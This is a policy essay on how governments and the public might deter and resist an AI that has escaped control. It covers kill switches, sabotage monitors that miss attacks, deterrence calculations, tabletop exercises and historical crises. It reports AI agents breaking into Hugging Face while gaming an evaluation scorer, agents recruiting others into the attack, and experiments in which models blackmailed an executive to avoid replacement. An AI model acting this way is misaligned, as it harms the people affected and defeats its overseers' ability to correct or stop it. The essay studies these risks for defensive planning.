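Since July, companies have announced several systems for stopping AI agents that misbehave. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning now includes alerts to staff. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants to shut agents down without needing a human decision. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

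Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes other approaches. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that cancels the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Anthropic uses AI to watch other AI for sabotage. It ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten trials and missed half of the 40 every time.

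All of these systems depend on someone still controlling the machines or accounts that the agent uses. They make an escape less likely, and they would have been useful in July, but a developer's pause button would not affect copies on stolen servers abroad. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would make advanced chips run only with a valid licence, so an authority could switch off a chip even after it was stolen. Countries would have to agree to build this into all the most advanced chips, and its designers would have to make it much harder to bypass. Older chips without the feature would remain available for years.

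### Could anything deter a rogue AI?

Deleting copies of an AI weakens it whether or not it minds losing them, but works as punishment only if the AI does mind and believes that behaving well would prevent the loss. The second condition is much of what makes punishing an AI difficult, as a simple calculation shows.

Let V be the value the AI places on surviving and G what it expects to gain from an attack. Let d₁ be the chance that people delete it if it attacks, and d₀ the chance that they delete it anyway. The threat of deletion deters the attack when:

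(d₁ − d₀) × V > G

Suppose V is 100, and the AI expects a 0.9 chance of deletion if it attacks and a 0.8 chance if it behaves. The threat then deters only attacks worth less than 10 to the AI. If behaving well reduced its chance of deletion to 0.2, the threat would deter any attack worth less than 70. The threat is equally severe in both cases, and only the risk to an AI that behaves has changed.

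Governments in the January scenario are already deleting every copy they can find, so the AI has little to lose by attacking and could even gain if an attack made them stop. To use deletion as a deterrent, they would have to spare some copies as long as the AI behaved, which is close to what it is demanding. A government therefore has to choose how much to delete now to limit the AI's ability to attack, and how much to spare so that it can still threaten deletion. Against an AI that could rebuild and attack again, most would surely choose to delete what they could.

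Threats may also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, models working for a fictional company discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, two of the models tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The setting was artificial and left the models few other options, but the results suggest that some systems will act to avoid replacement. People may therefore be able to threaten such systems with replacement, but doing so could make them more dangerous.

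Losing one copy might matter very little to an AI that has thousands. Some of the July agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances in the evaluation, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues found that recruiters among the agents looked for volunteers that were nearly out of time and so had little to lose. Other agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to obstruct it. A government might be able to exploit such divisions, for instance by offering to spare copies that revealed where others were hiding. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, so a government should not expect many informers.

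Hardware and money are more practical targets, because taking them away does damage even if the AI doesn't care about losing them. An AI needs money to rent servers, and investigators have some experience seizing money from criminals. The US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021. Destroying computers is a less practical threat, because they usually belong to someone else and may be doing useful work. Punishing the developer is easier still. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law. But a prosecution would deter an AI only if the AI cared what happened to the company.

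Some scholars would rather give AI systems more to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would each have reason to attack first. Rights to own property and make contracts would let both sides gain from trade, and an AI that attacked would lose those gains. Anthropic has taken a much smaller step by promising to preserve the weights of the models it has released to the public. An AI that expects to be stored rather than deleted has a little less reason to run away. Both ideas are better suited to preventing an attack than to ending one, because the public is unlikely to grant rights or protections to an AI that has just killed several hundred people.

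In principle, the most effective threat would target the AI's goals. An AI that wanted above all to make a certain company rich might back down if the government threatened to dissolve the company. The July agents might have stopped attacking Hugging Face if they had known that the attack could not improve their scores. They continued largely to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

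To make that kind of threat, people have to know what the AI wants. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which was hard to tell from the damage alone. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but the investigators still called some of their answers preliminary. A government facing the January AI might have little evidence of its goals except its letters, and an extortionist has good reasons not to reveal what it would most hate to lose.

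## Whom people and governments act against when the AI is out of reach

A president who did not know how to hurt a rogue AI would still have to respond in the first week. He could act against a rival state, the company that built the system, or the owners of the machines it runs on. The public could turn on the same targets or on the president. In a RAND exercise, officials and analysts made some of these choices, and past attacks show which ones the public has supported.

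### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in the spring. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One run had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts. The players acted as cabinet members advising the president on national security.

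Each run of the game began with a cyberattack that nobody could attribute. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. In every run the players argued about who was responsible, and their advice depended heavily on the answer. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.

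A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They sent no messages, and nobody knew their goals. Players in all four runs now thought cooperation with China was vital and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a crisis.

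In the first week, the players had not decided to fight China, because they wanted to act against it only if it was guilty. But they saw that confronting China was incompatible with seeking its help. A president who had sent warships towards Taiwan could hardly expect Beijing to help lock down networks a week later. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They found some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

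All four groups looked for a way to strike the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, whose many problems Vermeer described in his own study. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they still wanted to counterattack. This fits the experiments in which people supported retaliation without knowing whom it would hit.

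Two of the groups chose to discuss the public. In the first week they worried about panic, and in the second about vigilantes. Some players thought civilians could help, as they do in civil defence, perhaps by destroying machines that the AI might use. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck the systems needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement.

In the spring of 2020, after false claims that 5G signals caused or spread Covid-19, arsonists set fire to dozens of British phone masts. Many of the masts carried no 5G equipment, and one served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. The arsonists were a tiny minority, but they are evidence that some people will attack machines when they cannot attack the cause of their trouble, and that they choose the machines badly. After an AI attack, arsonists would have a better reason to target data centres, because some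 of these would hold copies of the AI, but they would have no way to tell which ones.

The exercise is better evidence about officials than about anyone else, because its players only imagined how the public would react. The organisers also told them who the attacker was, while a real president would rely on investigators who might disagree. Because the AI made no demands, no player had to choose between refusing and settling. Players did want to understand the AI's motives so that someone could communicate with it, which could be a first step towards bargaining.

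### When the state has backed the developer

In table-top exercises in 2026, European officials faced a different problem, because their own government had supported the company within reach. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional, publicly funded model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Because the attackers were people, the exercises don't show how officials would fight a rogue AI.

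The story does show why a government might hesitate to act against a developer. Doing so meant admitting that the state had failed to supervise the company, and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also relied on the company to tell them how dangerous its model was. In the second part, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first company.

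An American president could be in much the same position in January, especially if the army and the intelligence agencies used the developer's other models. He would then have a motive to direct public anger elsewhere, and a foreign rival would be the most convenient target.

### From September 11 to Iraq

The US response to September 11 is a rough precedent. The United States first retaliated against al-Qaeda and the Afghan government that sheltered it, and in March 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had taken no part in the attacks.

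In a *Time*/CNN poll two days after the September 11 attacks, 78% of Americans said it was likely that the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein was personally involved. In a *Washington Post* poll in August 2003, the figure was still 69%. Many commentators blamed the Bush administration for this belief, but the political scientists Scott Althaus and Devon Largio pointed out that it was widespread before the administration began its case for war. They also found that very few people named Hussein when pollsters asked an open question about who was responsible, though people accepted him as a suspect once someone suggested him.

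Many Americans were hostile to Iraq before the September 11 attacks. In February 2001, 52% told Gallup that they favoured sending troops to remove Hussein. The figure rose to 74% that November and fell to 53% by August 2002. This supports the premise that people use an attack as a reason to act against opponents they already have. It also suggests that displaced blame can fade within a year unless leaders sustain it, as the Bush administration did when it campaigned for the war that autumn.

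Americans who held false beliefs about Iraq were more likely to support the invasion. In 2003, Steven Kull and colleagues at the University of Maryland asked Americans whether investigators had found clear evidence that Hussein worked closely with al-Qaeda, whether troops had found banned weapons in Iraq, and whether world opinion favoured the war. Among people who got all three right, 23% supported the war, compared with 86% of those who got all three wrong. These figures do not show that the errors caused the support, because supporters may have believed whatever justified the war. George W. Bush said in September 2003 that there was no evidence of Iraqi involvement in the September 11 attacks.

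The Iraq War is a troubling precedent for a misattributed AI attack, because China would be as familiar a suspect as Iraq was, and Americans already give rivals less benefit of the doubt. But the war also weakens the argument that people turn their anger on others because the attacker is out of reach. By 2003, American forces had destroyed al-Qaeda's camps and overthrown the Taliban government that sheltered it. Bin Laden was still in hiding, but the United States had punished many of the people responsible for 9/11, and most Americans supported attacking Iraq anyway. People might therefore blame China or someone else even if they could reach the AI.

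After the September 11 attacks, some Americans also took revenge on Muslims in their own country. The FBI recorded 28 hate crimes against Muslims in 2000 and 481 in 2001. Four days after the attacks, a gunman in Mesa, Arizona, killed Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh who owned a petrol station, apparently mistaking him for a Muslim. After an AI attack, people could similarly target engineers, data-centre workers and anyone they suspected of helping the AI.

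### Blaming the government that failed to protect

People could also blame their own government. Ratner writes in *The Blame Game* that governments often take much of the blame for failing to prevent insurgent attacks, and that insurgents count on this. The study he describes found the opposite, at least in the short run.

On 21 June 2012, five Taliban fighters stormed a lakeside hotel outside Kabul, killed 15 civilians and took 50 hostages. An Afghan research centre happened to be surveying Kabul residents that week, so Deglow and Sundberg (2021), in *To Blame or to Support?*, could compare people interviewed before the attack with people interviewed after it. Those interviewed afterwards were 65% more likely to trust parliament, 32% more likely to trust the provincial government and 12% more likely to trust the police, in whom trust was already higher. A rally effect evidently does not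 require a peaceful country or a government that people already admire.

Years of attacks had a different effect. Inkstick Media's *What Does Legitimacy Mean?* describes another study by Deglow and Sundberg, which used a survey of 31,720 Afghans between 2007 and 2012 and found that more violence meant less faith in the police. By 2019, only 47% of Afghans had confidence in parliament. Open Society Foundations' *Afghans Blame U.S.—Not Insurgents—For Instability* reports that many Afghans also held international forces at least as responsible as the insurgents, although the insurgents may have caused more of the civilian casualties. Only part of this blame was displaced, because foreign troops had themselves killed civilians and wrongly detained people.

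In the January scenario, the number of attacks may therefore matter more than their size. People would probably trust the government more after one terrible week, but they would question its usefulness if blackouts returned every few days until March.

A false accusation could speed this up. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spain's government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group, and kept doing so as the evidence increasingly pointed to Islamists. Ratner notes that Spaniards rallied, though not around the ruling party, which lost the election. The party's support for the Iraq war was already unpopular, so nobody can say how many votes it lost because of the accusation. A president who blamed China for an attack by an American company's AI would run the same risk.

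### Reactions to the AI incidents of 2026

The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 are a weak test of this, because they caused no mass deaths and came with no demands, but they show whom people blamed when software carried out the attack directly.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

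Most of the distrust in these figures probably predates the summer's news. The share of people telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance in a sample of 1,277. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger change, with 66% wanting more regulation, up six points since December 2025, though a lot besides the intrusions happened in those ten months.

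The public showed no sign of rallying behind the president. In late September, 31% of adults approved of how Donald Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, so he was not offering to lead a fight against it. The incidents also did not include the single dramatic event that a rally usually needs. A president who took charge after several hundred deaths could get a very different response.

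According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, apparently a repost of a newspaper report, volunteer sign-ups to the campaign group PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. If those numbers are right, his warning drew more volunteers than the attack did.

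A few people turned to violence, but the worst cases came before the summer. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes two attacks in April. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody died in either attack. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examined this record for the Center for Strategic and International Studies and found no coordinated campaign.

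Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) reported that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory in September and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. In July, the Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) had found that most opposition to data centres concerned electricity, water and the economy, and that credible threats made up only a small part of it. People who already resented the industry for their power bills would have a far stronger grievance if one of its AI systems cut off their power.

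The official response was mild. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies at the end of that month, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the breach cannot have caused it. At the White House, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. After the November elections, the Business Times commentary *大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险* complained that the intrusions had brought no consequences except an investigation in Australia, whereas a human employee who did the same would face criminal charges.

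The same commentary lists several bills that members of Congress proposed after the intrusions. One, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Hawley, would class AI systems as products, which would make it easier to sue over harm the systems cause. Another would create a safety board with the power to evaluate models before release. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he dislikes.

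No one blamed China either. In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, which Washington said would include a channel for incidents, much like the one RAND's players had wanted. This is mildly encouraging, but by then OpenAI had identified the agents as its own. In RAND's exercise, China came under suspicion while the attacker was still unknown, and the 2026 incidents did not test how governments would behave under that uncertainty.

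Some advocates of regulation think people blame the machines too much. In The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, a writer from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, objects to politicians who attribute emotions and motives to AI "agents". She thinks this leads people to look for ways to punish the agents instead of examining the companies that build them. She also argues that calling AI unstoppable breeds defeatism. If she is right about whom people try to punish, a talking AI could draw anger away from its developer, and Danaher's retribution gap would be narrower than he feared.

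### Does it help to punish someone within reach?

Anger at a developer can make a country safer if it forces the company to act. But investigators also need the company's cooperation. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and RAND's players noted that most people with the skills to analyse an AI work for private companies. A developer that expected its executives to go to prison might wait for legal advice before admitting the system was its own.

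American aviation law handles a similar conflict by separating the investigation of an accident's causes from lawsuits over damages. Victims' lawyers cannot use the official accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, so airlines have less reason to obstruct the investigators. Within two weeks of September 11, Congress had limited the airlines' liability and set up a fund for victims. In November it took airport screening away from private contractors, whom many people blamed for letting the hijackers through. That anger changed how the country protected its aircraft, though it did nothing to al-Qaeda. Anger after an AI attack could also change how the country protects itself if Congress demanded access to the developer's records and engineers in the first week and left the trials until later.

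The invasion of Iraq, by contrast, took special forces and surveillance aircraft away from Afghanistan while bin Laden was still at large, and it divided the United States from France and Germany. Losing partners would do more damage in a campaign against a distributed AI, because each country controls the machines on its own territory.

Extending the calculation about copies shows how much countries outside the joint effort matter. Suppose that cooperating countries delete a copy in five days, so that it makes 0.5 new copies on average, as before, while engineers in other countries take fifteen days, so that it makes 1.5. If half of all new copies land in those other countries, each copy makes one new copy on average and the number of copies stays constant. If more than half do, the number grows. An AI that sent every new copy to those countries would keep growing however quickly engineers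 worked in the cooperating countries.

Judging by these numbers, which are invented, China's cooperation could decide whether the AI grows or shrinks, because so many of the world's computers are there. Suing the developer would lose the defence some goodwill and take up a few engineers' time, but accusing Beijing by mistake could mean that nobody in China helps to hunt the AI.

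## Depending on the systems that are under attack

Even a government that knew where every copy of the AI was running might hesitate to switch off the machines, because some of them would also be processing card payments, storing hospital records or scheduling deliveries. Shutting down those machines would add to the hardship the AI had caused.

Dependence on the systems under attack could weaken resolve in three ways. It makes resisting more painful, because fighting the AI means shutting down things people need. It makes a rally harder to sustain, because leaders and citizens need communications they trust to learn that others are holding out. It can also lead people to care more about getting the systems back than about getting rid of the attacker.

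### AI and the cloud in 2025 and 2026

Many organisations now rent the computers they rely on from cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group. This concentration helps people hunting for an AI because they have only a few companies to call, but it also means that one shutdown can affect thousands of businesses.

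AI has spread quickly but often not deeply. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. At the end of that year, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but a firm could say so even if its staff only used a chatbot to draft emails. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that had already adopted AI. Almost a quarter of them made at least moderate use of AI agents, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

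Most of these firms could probably manage without AI for a few weeks, but far fewer could manage without the cloud. In the January scenario, the harm from resisting would therefore come less from losing AI than from losing the computers it shares with other software. That could change as companies hand over more of their work to AI.

### Switching off the AI's hosts

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

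Delta blamed CrowdStrike for the outage and sued it, but the US Transportation Department investigated Delta because other airlines had recovered faster. Whoever is slow to end an outage can share the blame with the company that caused it, so a president whose engineers are deliberately keeping systems off could be blamed too.

The cloud outages of late 2025 affected more services for less time. On 20 October a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and many other services for up to 15 hours. Nine days later Microsoft's cloud failed for several hours, and the Scottish Parliament postponed votes because its electronic voting system had stopped working. On 18 November a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, interrupted ChatGPT and X. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the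 Amazon outage by calling for the break-up of big technology companies.

These failures show how far a fault can spread, but they are poor evidence about resolve. Engineers fixed most of the damage within a day and no one was demanding anything in return, so nobody had to decide whether to leave the systems off.

In January the government would have to decide that again and again. Suppose engineers find copies of the AI in a data centre and cut the power to the building. A payroll company that rents servers there can't pay its clients' staff, and a chain of pharmacies can't check prescriptions. The people affected know that the government ordered the shutdown, so they complain to their governors and members of Congress, who ask the president to spare the data centres in their own states. The AI can keep running in any data centre the president exempts.

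Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise doubted whether the United States could shut down machines such as robots, vehicles and industrial controls on a wide scale. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and a way to disconnect it selectively. They also expected their own emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates of these effects that nobody could give them. The problem grows if killing a rogue AI requires killing large parts of the internet, as Vox said it might.

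How much disruption a shutdown causes depends heavily on how precisely engineers can target it. Suppose they find copies of the AI in 300 data centres, each with 1,000 customers, and the AI is using five customer accounts in each. Switching off the buildings would cut off 300,000 customers, while closing only the affected accounts would cut off 1,500. These numbers are invented, but Jackson writes that the activity of one customer's misbehaving AI is hard to pick out from everything else running in a data centre. He wants operators to build the ability to map that activity and stop it selectively. He also warns that emergency services and local AI firms may be unable to work out what to shut down in time unless they have prepared together.

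### Knowing that others are holding out

Electricity and communications failed together in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation reports that a cascade lasting about 90 seconds cut off all the electricity both countries were drawing from the grid. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, the failure affected 60 million people, stopped trains and payment systems, and cut network traffic by 83%.

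In a survey that week by Spain's public polling institute (CIS, *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025), 88% rated the behaviour of their neighbours and the people they met during the blackout as good or very good, and 78% said they had not been afraid. But almost 60% called the government's information insufficient. Most of them said they had needed to know more about the cause or about when the power would return, or that officials should have appeared sooner.

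Radio filled much of the gap. About half of the respondents already had a battery-powered set, and 62% listened to the radio that day. In Portugal, a complaints website surveyed about 3,000 people, and 84% said the loss of communications had been the hardest part (The Portugal News, 2025). People who answer surveys on a complaints website may be unusually dissatisfied, but more than half of the respondents in the Spanish survey also said they had missed their phones.

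A blackout of less than a day in mild spring weather is weak evidence of how people would behave in the sixth week of a winter crisis. There was also no enemy who might attack the radio stations or imitate them. But it shows that people can stay calm and helpful for a day without knowing what has happened, and that they soon want someone in authority to tell them.

Information matters more when people have to decide whether to hold out, because each refusal is worth more if others refuse too. Suppose the networks are down and a mayor in Ohio hears that Pennsylvania has agreed to leave the AI's copies alone. The story is false, but he can't check it. Holding out alone looks pointless, so he asks the local data centres to stop deleting copies as well. People in the next town then hear, correctly this time, that he has given in, and they press their own mayor to do the same.

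An AI could start such a rumour itself, perhaps with a recording of the governor's voice. Players in one of RAND's runs expected the rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they asked for a secure alternative. A government might need one mainly to reach its own officials, but citizens would also need a way to tell a real announcement from a forgery. Familiar local radio presenters and meetings in schools or churches might help them more than any new technology.

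The Iberian blackout also led to a long argument about its cause. In the CIS survey, 27% thought someone had caused it deliberately, for instance with a cyberattack. Energy Connects' *Sanchez Is Looking for a Culprit for Biggest Blackout in Spain* describes the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, looking for someone to hold responsible while the head of the grid operator defended her company. Critics of the government blamed its reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear power stations. By October, 70% of Spaniards believed at least one false story about the cause, according to Monzón (2025). That figure comes from CAAD's *Iberian Blackout Polling in Spain and UK* (2025), a survey commissioned by a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, so the choice of stories to test may have affected the total.

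The experts' final report came out in March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found no single cause but many interacting problems, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected too readily. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported that people were still arguing about renewables. If an AI claimed responsibility for its attack, the search for a cause would be shorter, but people could still spend months arguing about why the grid had been so easy to bring down.

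### Wanting the systems back

In the first days of the January attack, people would want the electricity back and the AI gone, and would see no conflict between the two. The two goals would conflict once the AI offered to restore hospital records in exchange for a pause in the deletions. Patients would ask when their treatment could resume, and newspapers would count the days since the last normal week. Before long, a politician would promise to have everything working by the end of the month, without saying what the AI would get in return.

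In April 2022, a criminal gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, shut down the tax and customs systems, and demanded $10 million, later raised to $20 million. It urged Costa Ricans to pressure their government to pay. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency and said the country was at war. Costa Rica refused to pay, and officials spent weeks processing customs forms on paper. Teachers whose salaries had not arrived protested, but they demanded their wages from the government, not a deal with the gang.

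This is one of the closest precedents for the scenario. The attacker was software and a group of anonymous people, mostly beyond the reach of Costa Rican police, and the country held out without punishing them. But the gang did not threaten to kill anyone, most homes kept their electricity, and the government could rebuild its systems without the gang's permission. The teachers' protest also shows how pressure to give in could begin, since people who want their wages can make refusal politically difficult without supporting the attacker.

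Few people would defend an AI that had just killed several hundred Americans, but some might well object if the government ordered every other AI system switched off as a precaution, partly because they might miss the ones they used. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with a newer one in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some said it was like losing a friend. Those users, however, had no reason to think GPT-4o was dangerous.

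### Gradual disempowerment

People can refuse an AI's demands partly because companies and governments still need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need also keeps economies and states serving human interests, and that AI could remove the need without any attack.

People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions can't function without them. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses mostly consist of people producing things for other people. Governments need citizens who pay taxes and officials who carry out orders, and even a dictator depends on guards, who could refuse to shoot.

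If AI did most of this work, the deliberate kind of influence would weaken too. A strike would achieve little if the employer could replace the strikers with software. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might give its citizens little say, as some oil states do, because it would need little from them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted the result, because firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, even before the machines had done so.

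That last step affects resolve most directly. A hospital can return to paper records only if some of its staff know how to use them, and a power company can run a substation by hand only if it still employs people who have done it. Each time one of these workers retires, refusing an AI's demands becomes slightly harder, although nobody has decided that it should. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts a related change in judgement, in which people hand over decisions to AI until deciding for themselves seems illogical. Officials who had reached that point might ask one AI whether to give in to another.

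*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future whose mechanisms are far from complete today. Most of the American economy still runs on human work, so its argument implies that people in January would keep a good deal of power to refuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which an attack that killed several hundred people could easily interrupt. Insurers might raise prices for companies that relied on AI, and hospitals might start training people to work without it. The slow loss of independence is therefore a weaker reason to expect the first attack to succeed than to expect a later one to be harder to resist.

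### Whom people blame for the hardship

Hardship does not always turn people against their own government. During a winter storm in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths, many from cold. There was no attacker, and Texans directed much of their anger at the company that ran the grid, whose chief executive lost his job within weeks.

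Ukrainians reacted very differently when an enemy cut off their electricity. Russia began a campaign of strikes on Ukraine's power system on 10 October 2022. Less than two weeks later, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked people what the country should do if the shelling of cities continued. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted to keep fighting, while 10% preferred negotiations to stop the shelling, even if that meant concessions. Ukraine had other reasons to resist, including recent victories and the fear of occupation, so the strikes may not have increased its resolve, but they plainly did not break it in the short run.

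The January attack would at first be much more like Ukraine's case than Texas's, since the AI would admit causing the blackout. It could become more like Texas's if people came to see later outages as the government's choice. A woman who can't get insulin because an AI disabled her pharmacy clearly has the AI to blame, but if the pharmacy is closed because federal engineers are searching its servers, she could blame either the AI or the government. The government could influence whom she blames by announcing each shutdown in advance, explaining what it would achieve and having insulin ready.

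### The AI needs electricity too

A rogue AI can't destroy everything people depend on without harming itself. Jackson counts data centres, and the power and water systems that keep them running, as infrastructure critical to AI. Many data centres have diesel generators, but these typically hold only a few days' fuel. After that, lorry drivers have to deliver more, and they need roads, fuel and some expectation of being paid. An AI that rents its servers with money from fraud also needs working payment systems.

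These needs limit threats to destroy whole systems more than they limit selective attacks. With copies in about thirty countries, the AI could black out Chicago while running on servers in Norway. It also has little use for hospital records, so it could withhold them indefinitely. The threat to the water plants is harder to judge because some data centres use public water for cooling. However, the AI could choose plants that serve none of the data centres it runs on.

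The AI would also depend on people to keep its hardware running, which gives them leverage. The technicians who replace failed chips and the drivers who bring diesel could refuse to work at sites hosting the AI, and for now few machines could take their place. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of leverage to fade, so an AI that waited for better robots before attacking would be in a much stronger position. But the AI and hospitals share many of the same sites, so a driver who refuses to refuel a data centre may also cut off systems that a cancer ward relies on.

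### Backups and rehearsed shutdowns

The most direct way to make refusal easier is to have a fallback method of doing the work. In March 2019 criminals locked thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay a ransom. Its staff ran many plants by hand with printed instructions, and some retired workers came back to help because they remembered the old methods. This fallback made refusal possible, but the attack had still cost the company about £45 million by that June. When hackers cut the power in Ukraine in 2015, crews likewise drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand.

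In the earlier model of resisting and complying, backups reduce the loss from resisting. They can therefore keep refusal worthwhile even when people have little hope of winning or think the AI will probably keep its word. Backups also weaken the AI's next threat.

RAND's players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Jackson suggests that individuals keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach, and that infrastructure operators preserve older or manual ways of working, although this costs money on top of the automated system. He thinks local governments should prepare other means of communication and find out before a crisis whether they have the legal authority to cut power to a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stronger cyber defences, public health plans and crisis communication protocols, but cautions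 that resilience should not become an excuse for neglecting prevention.

Many of these measures would be useful even if no AI went rogue. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that infrastructure able to withstand a superintelligence would also protect against a hostile state or a criminal using one. A hospital that can run on paper records is also better prepared for a storm. This makes the spending easier to defend to voters who doubt that the January scenario could happen.

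Some kinds of resilience could also help a rogue AI, however. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. A data centre with weeks of fuel and several independent network connections would survive a foreign attack better, but it would also be harder to cut off if a rogue AI were running inside it. Ensuring that a hospital can work without the data centre avoids this problem.

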